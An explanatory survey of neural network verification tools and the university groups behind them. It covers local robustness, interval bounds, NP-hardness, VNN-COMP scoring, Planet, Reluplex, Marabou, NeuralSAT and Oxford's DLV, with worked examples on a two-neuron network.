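# University groups behind neural network verifiers, and the tools they built

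## What a neural network verifier does

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated fact about a trained neural network for every input in some region, or to find an input for which the fact is false. Because a proof covers every input in the region, including those nobody has tested, verifiers interest people who want to put networks into aircraft or cars. Most of the work is academic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen competing tools, twelve from universities or public research institutes and one from an unaffiliated developer.

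### Properties and counterexamples

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in verified networks is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel brightnesses, the outputs are scores for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

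It is hard to say what "correct" means for such a function. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can write down mathematically which pixel patterns show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. So verification researchers settle for narrower statements that they can write down, called properties. A property consists of an input region and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. An input from the region whose output breaks the condition is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the property.

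A particularly popular property is local robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same answer for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. For example, a colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can move up or down by 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale, the property requires every image within these limits to get the original photo's label. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, express this condition as a margin: the score of the original class minus the score of its closest rival must stay above zero. Even with only whole-number brightness values, the limits allow up to 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so trying them one at a time is infeasible.

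Local robustness is a modest property. It doesn't require the label to be right (a network that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust), and it covers only images close to one photo. Other properties come from engineers who know what the network's inputs and outputs mean. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that advise an aircraft on avoiding a collision. Each takes five measurements and gives one of five pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the benchmark's properties, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

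A verifier can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. Many tools use terms from logic solvers, where SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Falsification means searching for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists. As Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) stress in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, it proves nothing when the search finds no counterexample. SobolBox, a falsification tool from IIT Gandhinagar, still answers "holds" based on its samples,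 and its developer labels those answers unsound.

A verifier's soundness claim usually concerns an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Applying the claim to the deployed network therefore requires a further argument. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order of additions can vary with the hardware. They built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and the verifiers they tested failed to bound what the deployed versions computed. They designed these networks to deceive, so the result does not mean that ordinary verified networks misbehave.

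### An example small enough for paper

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons.

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

The property is "y is at most 2.5", and it is true. The sum of two ReLUs always equals the largest of 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. Neither z1 nor z2 can exceed 2, and neither can their sum, which is 2·x1 because x2 cancels. So y is at most 2, which it reaches at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

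Nobody could do this by hand for a network with thousands of neurons. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the automatic method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation. It carries an interval, made up of a lower and an upper bound, for each neuron forward through the layers. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower bounds to the sum of their upper bounds. When one interval is subtracted from another, the new lower bound is the first interval's lower bound minus the second's upper bound, and the new upper bound is the first's upper bound minus the second's lower bound. ReLU replaces any negative bound with 0.

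- z1 runs from −1 + (−1) = −2 to 1 + 1 = 2.
- z2 runs from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 − (−1) = 2.
- ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2) each run from 0 to 2.
- y runs from 0 + 0 = 0 to 2 + 2 = 4.

The upper limit of 4 is above 2.5, so the method has not proved the property. It has not refuted it either, because it has found no input at which y exceeds 2.5. The method therefore returns "unknown", even though the property is true and y never exceeds 2.

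Every line except the last is exact, since z1 and z2 can each reach 2. The last line mistakenly adds the two maxima as though they could occur together. For z1 to be 2, both inputs must be 1, and then z2 is 0. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) also attributes the loss of precision to dependencies between neurons, which interval arithmetic misses because it handles each neuron separately.

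Geometrically, the network can produce only some of the pairs (ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2)), and the intervals replace them with the whole square from 0 to 2 in each direction. This square is a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every behaviour of the network. The method is sound because a condition that holds on the larger set must also hold for the network. If the condition fails on the larger set, the failure may be at a point like (2, 2) that no input can produce. Much research on verifiers is about finding better shapes for this set, and tighter shapes generally take more computation.

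Both neurons in the example are unstable. Their inputs can be negative or positive within the region, so the region does not settle which half of the ReLU applies. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) has the usual test: a neuron whose lower bound is above zero is active and simply outputs its input, one whose upper bound is zero or less is inactive and outputs zero, and any other neuron is unstable. Suppose the region were smaller, with x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Then z1 and z2 would both stay at 0.1 or above, both neurons would be active, and y would be plain 2·x1, with an exact maximum of 2. (Interval bounds would still give 3, because they have no way to cancel x2.)

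### Why exact answers are expensive

Once every unstable neuron is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function, which linear programming, a standard way of optimising under linear constraints, can analyse quickly. But two unstable neurons allow up to four combinations of states, twenty allow up to about a million, and fifty allow up to about 10^15. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives this doubling with each unstable neuron as the worst-case complexity for any exact verifier that distinguishes the two states.

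A better algorithm probably cannot avoid this in general, because finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a method that was fast on every instance would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Guy Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the proof and repaired them. To show that solutions can be checked quickly, they guess the state of each ReLU and then solve one linear program.

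The other half translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause has three parts and needs at least one of them to be true. Each input to the network stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can evaluate a clause, because 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has a fast solver for 3-SAT. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester uses the same idea to test verifiers for bugs. He encodes 100 formulas as networks, half of them satisfiable, so he knows the right verdicts in advance.

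Restricting the networks does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is hard for two-layer networks with one output over any input region that contains an open set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete at a width of four neurons. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs does help, which is why tool builders put so much effort into showing that neurons are stable.

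Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Deciding whether the property holds everywhere is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no known guarantee of a comparably short certificate that a property holds, so users mostly have to trust the verifier's code.

All of this concerns the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier, on 60,000 local robustness tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%, although the share reached 14% on one of the six networks. These networks came from training methods meant to produce provable robustness, so timeouts may be more common on other networks. Every tool builder therefore has to weigh using a relaxation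 alone, which is fast but often returns "unknown", against insisting on completeness and accepting timeouts. Many current tools take a middle course by using a fast relaxation inside branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes.

### How the field compares its tools

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, every year since 2020. Networks are supplied in ONNX, a general exchange format for trained networks, and properties in VNN-LIB, a format whose first version was a subset of the input language of SMT solvers. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines with more processor cores and machines with a graphics chip (GPU). Under the 2026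 rules, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running it through a reference copy of the network. They then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and all benchmarks count equally.

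### Two backgrounds

The people who build verifiers came from machine learning and automated reasoning. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) already placed the subject at the intersection of these two fields in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*.

Formal methods is the older discipline, used to prove properties of hardware and software. Researchers from several of its branches took up neural networks. SMT solving determines whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied, by combining Boolean search with a specialised solver for the arithmetic. Model checking explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that violates a requirement. Abstract interpretation analyses a program by running it on sets of values, represented by simple shapes, instead of on single values. Reachability analysis, which developed around control systems, computes all the states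 that a moving system such as a car can reach. Researchers with this training see a network as another program, a view Albarghouthi (2021) states explicitly in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. They also bring a high standard of verification. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) uses the verification of aircraft software as the standard that machine learning should meet.

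Machine-learning researchers came to verification through adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that flip a network's answer. They tend to treat verification as an optimisation problem, in which they look for the smallest margin in the region and the network is robust if that margin is positive. An attack that follows the gradient finds an input with a small margin, which gives an upper bound on the true minimum, and a relaxation gives a lower bound. Machine-learning groups also have GPUs and the software to use them. They can train a network so that its bounds are tight, whereas people who verify flight controllers ordinarily take the code as given.

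Cordeiro and colleagues describe the training and verification communities as having parallel pipelines that do not fully match. Training may optimise a different property from the one the verifier checks, and it uses floating-point numbers, whereas verification often assumes real numbers.

How much does a group's background affect the tools it builds? A plausible guess is that formal-methods groups start from an exact procedure and try to make it fast, while machine-learning groups start from a fast bound and try to make it tight. Formal-methods groups might also worry more about rounding errors and checkable proofs, while machine-learning groups might be more willing to accept "unknown" as an answer or a guarantee that holds only with high probability. A solver background may lead to stand-alone programs for ordinary processors, and a machine-learning background to libraries that other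 people can import into their training code.

The 2026 line-up gives some reason to doubt a neat division. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, has the architecture of an SMT solver but bounds networks by abstraction. CORA, a reachability tool from Munich, also trains robust networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN mainly uses bound propagation on GPUs, but for small networks it turns to mixed-integer programming (optimising linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers). According to Brix and colleagues, every team in 2020 used only CPUs. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on GPU machines. If the groups' backgrounds influenced their tools, the effect is probably easiest to see in the early versions, before years of shared benchmarks gave every team the same reasons to buy the same hardware.

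## Solver-based verifiers from Genoa, Stanford, the Hebrew University and George Mason, from 2010

The earliest neural network verifiers came from researchers who already had SMT solvers and tried them on a new kind of program. These solvers pair a Boolean engine with a solver for a theory T, a design called DPLL(T). For neural networks, T is usually linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

### A robot arm in Genoa

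In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella checked a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. In all 141 training examples the hand stayed within 0.35 metres of the centre, so they counted any prediction outside that range as unsafe. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to formally verify a learned function like this before.

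The network had only three hidden neurons, but these used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that linear arithmetic cannot express. Pulina and Tacchella therefore covered the curve with boxes of adjustable width and gave the boxes to a solver called HySAT. If nothing in the boxes led to an unsafe output, the network was safe too, because the boxes contain the curve. If HySAT found a violation, their tool, NEVER, ran the real network on the same input. If its output was safe, the violation came from the approximation, so NEVER narrowed the boxes and tried again.

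Within seconds, NEVER proved that the prediction always stays within 0.575 metres of the centre, and found an input that takes it beyond 0.55. The proven range was about 64% wider than the target. Retraining the network on the false alarms reduced the proven limit to 0.45 metres. Solving time rose steeply as the boxes got narrower. On one easy query, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with boxes 0.5 wide, 30 seconds with boxes 0.05 wide and 27 hours with boxes 0.005 wide. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put the limit of the Genoa approach at 20 hidden nodes.

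### Planet and its triangles

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and linear arithmetic can express each piece exactly, so ReLU networks don't need boxes. The difficulty is choosing between the pieces. Albarghouthi explains that an ordinary SMT solver leaves this choice to its Boolean engine, which may try every combination of active and inactive neurons and call the arithmetic solver for each one.

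Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, kept the Boolean engine but added a relaxation of the whole network, so that it could discard many combinations at once. His tool, Planet, describes an unstable neuron with input c, output d and input bounds l and u by three inequalities:

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ c
- d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

Together, the three inequalities enclose the bent line of the ReLU in a triangle. In the example network, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2, so the third inequality becomes d ≤ c/2 + 1. Adding it for the two neurons gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2. The upper bound on y is therefore 3, which is lower than the 4 from interval bounds but still above 2.5.

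Planet can do better by using the query. To prove that y is at most 2.5, a solver checks whether y can be 2.5 or more (these solvers normally ignore the borderline case). If y is at least 2.5, then x1 + 2 must be too, so x1 is at least 0.5, and z1 and z2 are both at least −0.5. These bounds make the triangles thinner, and the third inequality becomes d ≤ 0.8c + 0.4. Now y is at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This contradicts the query, so Planet has proved the property without considering any neuron's two states separately.

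On larger networks this is rarely enough, so Planet's Boolean engine starts fixing neurons as active or inactive. After each choice, a linear programming solver checks whether the relaxation still has a solution. If it doesn't, Planet records that combination of states as impossible in a conflict clause and never tries it again. Shorter clauses rule out more combinations, so Planet also identifies which choices caused the contradiction and leaves the others out of the clause.

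Ehlers tested Planet on a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, including max-pooling nodes, which output their largest input and which Reluplex did not support. Planet proved in under two minutes that changing the brightness of pixels by up to 8%, except near the border, could not make the network classify a certain 3 as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it ran out of time after four hours. Planet's search was weaker than its relaxation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that Planet has no heuristic for deciding which neurons to split first, although its relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's. In Ehlers' own tests on a vehicle-collision network, the commercial optimiser Gurobi was too slow to be practical by itself, but it was slightly faster than Planet in most cases once he added Planet's triangle relaxation.

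### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, all then at Stanford, released Reluplex a few months before Planet. They changed the arithmetic solver itself. The name combines ReLU with simplex, the standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps all the equations true, but temporarily allows some values to violate their bounds. It corrects these values one at a time by adjusting other variables that can still move within their own bounds. If a value is out of bounds and no other variable can be adjusted to correct it, the constraints have no solution.

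Reluplex extends this tolerance to ReLUs. Each ReLU gets one variable b for its input and another variable f for its output, and the two may temporarily disagree. The search then goes as follows:

1. Use ordinary simplex steps to bring every variable within its bounds.
2. Look for a pair that breaks the rule f = max(0, b). If there is none, the assignment is a real counterexample.
3. Repair a broken pair by changing b to match f or f to match b. This may push other variables out of bounds, so go back to step 1.
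4. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split it. Solve one case with b at least 0 and another with b at most 0.

The table traces the query "y is at least 2.5" on the example network, with interval bounds of −2 to 2 for each b and 0 to 2 for each f.

| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too small |
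| Simplex raises y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | both ReLU pairs |
| Repair neuron 1 by raising b1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | neuron 2 |
| Repair neuron 2 by raising b2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | neuron 1 |

The first repair raises b1 to 2, which forces both inputs to 1 and makes neuron 1 satisfy the ReLU rule. But neuron 2 still violates it, with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Raising b2 to 0.5 would push x1 to 1.25, so simplex lowers b1 to compensate, and neuron 1 violates the rule again. Raising b1 back to 2 returns the search to the third row. Other repairs would give different numbers, but they cannot succeed either, since no input takes y above 2.

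Relying on repairs alone, Reluplex would split neuron 1 after five attempts. If it is inactive, f1 is 0 and y equals f2, which is at most 2, so the bounds rule this case out immediately. If it is active, neuron 2 needs no split of its own. Since f1 is at most 2 and y is at least 2.5, f2 must be at least 0.5, and a ReLU with a positive output is active. With both neurons active, y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, so Reluplex answers UNSAT. (In practice Reluplex also tightens bounds as it goes. The same reasoning gives f1 a minimum of 0.5, so it may not have to split neuron 1 either.)

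If a query has a solution, repairs alone may find it, as in the small worked example that Katz and colleagues give. Each split also adds bounds that can tighten others, and they found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. When a contradiction comes from an early split, Reluplex can undo all the later splits at once, a technique borrowed from SAT solvers.

### The ACAS Xu study

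Julian and Kochenderfer had worked on the networks that made Reluplex famous, which were built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out errors on untested inputs.

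Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Some apply to nearly all the networks and others to only one, so checking them took 171 queries. The times below are totals that exclude queries that timed out.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
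| 2: in a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never counts as the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4: with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 5 to 10: consistent advice in a particular region, one network each | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours |

Reluplex settled all but five of the queries, although one proof took 50 hours. The 35 failures of property 2 came from a bias towards repeating the previous advice, which the researchers later judged acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

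Proof times rose steeply with the size of the region. For one of the five points they tested for local robustness, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove global robustness, which requires similar outputs for any two nearby inputs. This means encoding two copies of the network, and it worked only on small networks.

They compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none. All eight queries had solutions, so the test measured how quickly each program could find an input, but it gives little evidence of how quickly each could prove that none exists.

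The proofs were also vulnerable to rounding errors. SMT solvers normally compute with exact fractions, but Reluplex needed millions of steps and used floating-point numbers for speed. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness, and suggested a possible remedy, which was to produce proofs that another program could check.

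### Marabou

Reluplex was a prototype built on a modified open-source linear solver. In 2019 a larger team rewrote it from scratch as Marabou, with its own simplex engine. Katz had moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which continued to develop the tool with Stanford. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020), from the Hebrew University, reported that Marabou performed significantly better when it worked on simplified networks.

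*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the tool that replaces Reluplex as the default procedure with DeepSoI, which adapts the sum of infeasibilities method from convex optimisation. Reluplex repairs one violated ReLU constraint at a time and may violate another in the process. DeepSoI adds up the violations across all the ReLUs and searches for an assignment that reduces the total. If the total reaches 0, the assignment satisfies every ReLU constraint and is a counterexample.

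In the third row of the table above, neuron 1 is correct and neuron 2 has an output of 0.5 where it should have 0, so the total is 0.5. In the fourth row, neuron 1 is off by 0.5 and the total is the same. The repair did not reduce the total error, which would be hard to see by looking at one neuron at a time. The total can never be below 0.5 here, because the query requires an output of 2.5 and the real network's output cannot exceed 2. DeepSoI searches partly at random, so failing to reach 0 does not prove that 0 is unreachable, and Marabou still has to split. The search also helps Marabou choose which ReLU to split, because it picks the one with the largest estimated effect on the total.

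Marabou 2.0 also drew heavily on bound propagation. Reluplex treated a network as a list of equations and made no use of its layers. Marabou 2.0 reconstructs the layers from the equations, even if the user entered them by hand, and propagates bounds through the layers. It offers seven ways of doing this, from plain intervals to mixed-integer programming. The default is DeepPoly/CROWN, a method based on linear bounds. Marabou 2.0 recomputes the bounds at every new state of the search and passes them straight back to the solver. By 2024, the best-known descendant of Reluplex therefore combined an exact search with the kind of fast bounds usually associated with machine-learning groups.

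Marabou 2.0 is faster partly because it gives every ReLU an extra variable a, equal to its output minus its input, which can never be negative. To make the neuron active, the solver only has to set the upper bound of a to 0, instead of adding an equation and rebuilding its tables. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. On 745 queries from four applications, Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

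Marabou came second overall in VNN-COMP 2023, with the highest score of any tool that ran only on CPUs. It does not appear in the competition reports for 2025 or 2026. The lack of GPU support is a plausible reason, since most of the 2026 entrants used GPUs and Marabou's developers were still planning to add GPU support in 2024. The competition's standard files may also fail to test Marabou's strengths, such as letting users add their own constraints in Python, including constraints between several networks or between copies of one network. Researchers have used such constraints to check whether users of a computing cluster can get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating what they need, and to find infinite loops in a robot's navigation by chaining copies of its controller. Marabou is also the default verifier of Vehicle, a language for connecting proofs about networks to proofs about the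 larger systems that contain them.

### Proofs that another program can check

At first, Marabou's users had to trust its UNSAT answers. In 2022 Omri Isac, Barrett, Min Zhang and Katz added an option to produce a certificate with each one.

The certificates depend on the Farkas lemma, a result about linear constraints. For a set of equations with bounds on the variables, either there is a solution or there is a weighted sum of the equations that no values within the bounds can satisfy. The weights prove that there is no solution, and although finding them may take a lot of work, checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

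Take the case of the example network in which both neurons are active, so that a1 and a2 are 0. The equations are:

- x1 + x2 − b1 = 0
- x1 − x2 − b2 = 0
- f1 + f2 − y = 0
- f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
- f2 − b2 − a2 = 0

Adding the first three equations and subtracting the last two cancels every b and f, leaving 2·x1 − y + a1 + a2 = 0. But x1 is at most 1, y is at least 2.5 and a1 and a2 are 0, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0. The certificate for this case is the five weights 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, which a checker can verify regardless of how Marabou found them.

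A full certificate is a tree that records every split, with a set of weights at each end point. It also contains the bounds that Marabou derived from the ReLU rule, each with a justification. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with mild overhead according to Wu and colleagues. The certificates had more than 1.46 million end points in total, an average of about 13,000 each. They can be this large even though they are simple to check, as expected for a problem with no known short proofs. The checker confirmed over 99.99% of the end points, and an SMT solver handled the rest. In 2024, certificate production still didn't work with some of Marabou's other features, such as parallel solving.

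This first checker was also a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so it had some of the same problems as the verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover and computes with exact numbers. They proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. The proof required a formal version of the Farkas lemma for network queries, which they wrote using polynomials instead of matrices.

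On average, the exact checker takes more than four and a half times as long as the original verification and checking. That seems acceptable for a result that someone wants to certify, but probably not for everyday use. Users now have to trust much less code, but the proof starts from the constraints Marabou generates and doesn't show that they match the deployed network, which rounds its own sums.

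### Remembering what failed

Users often run a verifier on many similar queries. To find the largest distance at which a classifier is robust, for example, they try one distance, then a smaller or larger one, and so on. Marabou used to start every query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed it to keep its conflicts between queries. Conflicts are combinations of neuron states that Marabou has found to be impossible.

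Old conflicts are safe to reuse only if the new query refines the old one, meaning that the network is the same and the new input region and set of bad outputs both lie inside the old ones. Anything impossible under the looser conditions is still impossible under the stricter ones. In the example network, "neuron 1 is inactive" is a conflict for the query "y is at least 2.5". It is still a conflict for "y is at least 2.7", or if x1 is restricted to values from 0 to 1. It is not a conflict for "y is at least 1.5", because x1 = 0.9 and x2 = −1 make neuron 1 inactive and give y = 1.9.

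At the start of a query, Marabou loads the conflicts it may reuse into CaDiCaL, a SAT solver. During the search, CaDiCaL checks each partial set of choices against them. If the choices contain a known conflict, Marabou abandons that branch without further arithmetic. If they are one choice short of a conflict, CaDiCaL fixes the remaining neuron in its other state, which also tightens the bounds.

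Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse in searches for the robustness distance, in verification that splits the input region into smaller pieces, and in finding small sets of input features that are enough to determine the network's answer. The best speedup over Marabou without reuse was 1.9 times, which is useful but modest and doesn't show how Marabou compares with other current verifiers. The method could work in any verifier that splits ReLUs. In a search for the robustness distance, conflicts found at one distance can be reused only at smaller distances. After a successful proof, the search moves to a larger distance, so it can't reuse the conflicts from that proof.

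### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, from ThanhVu Nguyen's group at George Mason University, was designed with clause learning from the start and follows DPLL(T) closely. Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable that is true if the neuron is active. The Boolean engine picks a value for one variable, derives what follows from its existing clauses, and passes the partial assignment to the theory solver. If the theory solver finds a contradiction, the engine identifies which choices caused it, learns a clause that forbids that combination, and jumps back to an earlier point in the search.

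NeuralSAT differs from Reluplex mainly in its theory solver. Reluplex adjusts values until the ReLUs agree, whereas NeuralSAT computes bounds on a relaxation of the network under the current choices and finds a contradiction when those bounds exclude the output in the query. In the example network, setting neuron 1 to inactive lowers the upper bound on y to 2, which is below 2.5. NeuralSAT can then learn the one-item clause "neuron 1 is active" and skip the inactive state from then on. This saves no work on a network this small, but on a large one, a clause that mentions three neurons can rule out the same bad combination in thousands of distant branches. Plain branch and bound would have to derive the contradiction again in each of them.

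The bounds also make NeuralSAT easier to run on GPUs than a simplex solver, whose steps depend on one another. In this respect NeuralSAT is more like the machine-learning tools than like Reluplex, although its outer loop is closer to a textbook SMT solver than Reluplex's was.

NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on proofs, using a format that other verifiers can produce. Each proof records the tree of activation patterns, meaning which neurons the verifier assumed to be active or inactive in each branch. Marabou's certificates supply the weights that refute the end point of each branch, so their checker only has to do arithmetic. A tree of activation patterns is more compact and easier for the verifier to produce, but its checker must prove that each end point is impossible, and so needs a solver that users can trust.

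## Model-checking groups at Oxford, Liverpool and Imperial College, from 2016

Model checking, a branch of formal methods, explores every state a system can reach. For the traffic lights at a crossing, a state is a combination of colours. A model checker follows every possible change of colour and looks for a state in which both roads have green. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of changes that leads to it.

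Two British groups came to neural networks from this field. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford develops PRISM, a model checker for systems that behave partly at random. Its answers are often probabilities, such as the chance that a message arrives within a second. Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London built MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents that each act on their own information. It can check what an agent knows and what a group of agents can achieve together. (OVAL, another Oxford group that works on verifiers, is separate from Kwiatkowska's.)

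An image classifier has no obvious states to explore, because it takes one image and returns one label. Kwiatkowska's group treated the images as states. Lomuscio's group encoded the network as an optimisation problem and used a commercial solver for the search.

### DLV and its small steps

The first Oxford method came out shortly before Reluplex. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) start from a given image and apply small changes, which they call manipulations, one after another until the image leaves a region around the original. Their tool, DLV, checks the network's answer after each change. Pixels take whole-number brightness values, so the region contains finitely many images and the search could in principle check them all.

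Huang and colleagues call a manipulation minimal if breaking it into smaller steps could not reveal a class that neither of its ends has. They prove that if every manipulation is minimal and the manipulations cover the region, a search that checks only the ends of each manipulation and finds no change of class proves the whole region safe. They also admit that computing minimal manipulations is impractical.

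To get around this, DLV repeats the search deeper in the network, changing the values of hidden neurons instead of pixels. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to find both a region in the next layer that covers the old one and steps small enough that a series of them can reproduce each old step. When DLV finds a change of class in a hidden layer, it works backwards through the layers to look for an input that produces those neuron values, and discards the result if none exists.

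Their smallest experiment shows why it helps to check hidden layers as well as the input layer. The network had two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and it classified points as above or below a curve. In the input layer, DLV checked the original point and its eight neighbours one unit away. All nine got the same class, although the class did change elsewhere in the region. DLV found the change only when it manipulated two neurons in the first hidden layer.

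On image networks the guarantee depends on further assumptions. Steps that refine the previous layer exactly tend to be so small that the search takes too long, so DLV accepts an approximate match. It also replaces one large search with several small ones by splitting the neurons into groups, called features, on the assumption that each group can be manipulated independently. It changes only the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average, so a verdict of "safe" does not cover the others.

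| Network | Parameters | Hidden values DLV could change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 | A change of class for most images, in up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 1,250,858 | 500 | An adversarial example in anything from seconds to 20 minutes |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | One street sign became a "bird house", another counted as safe |

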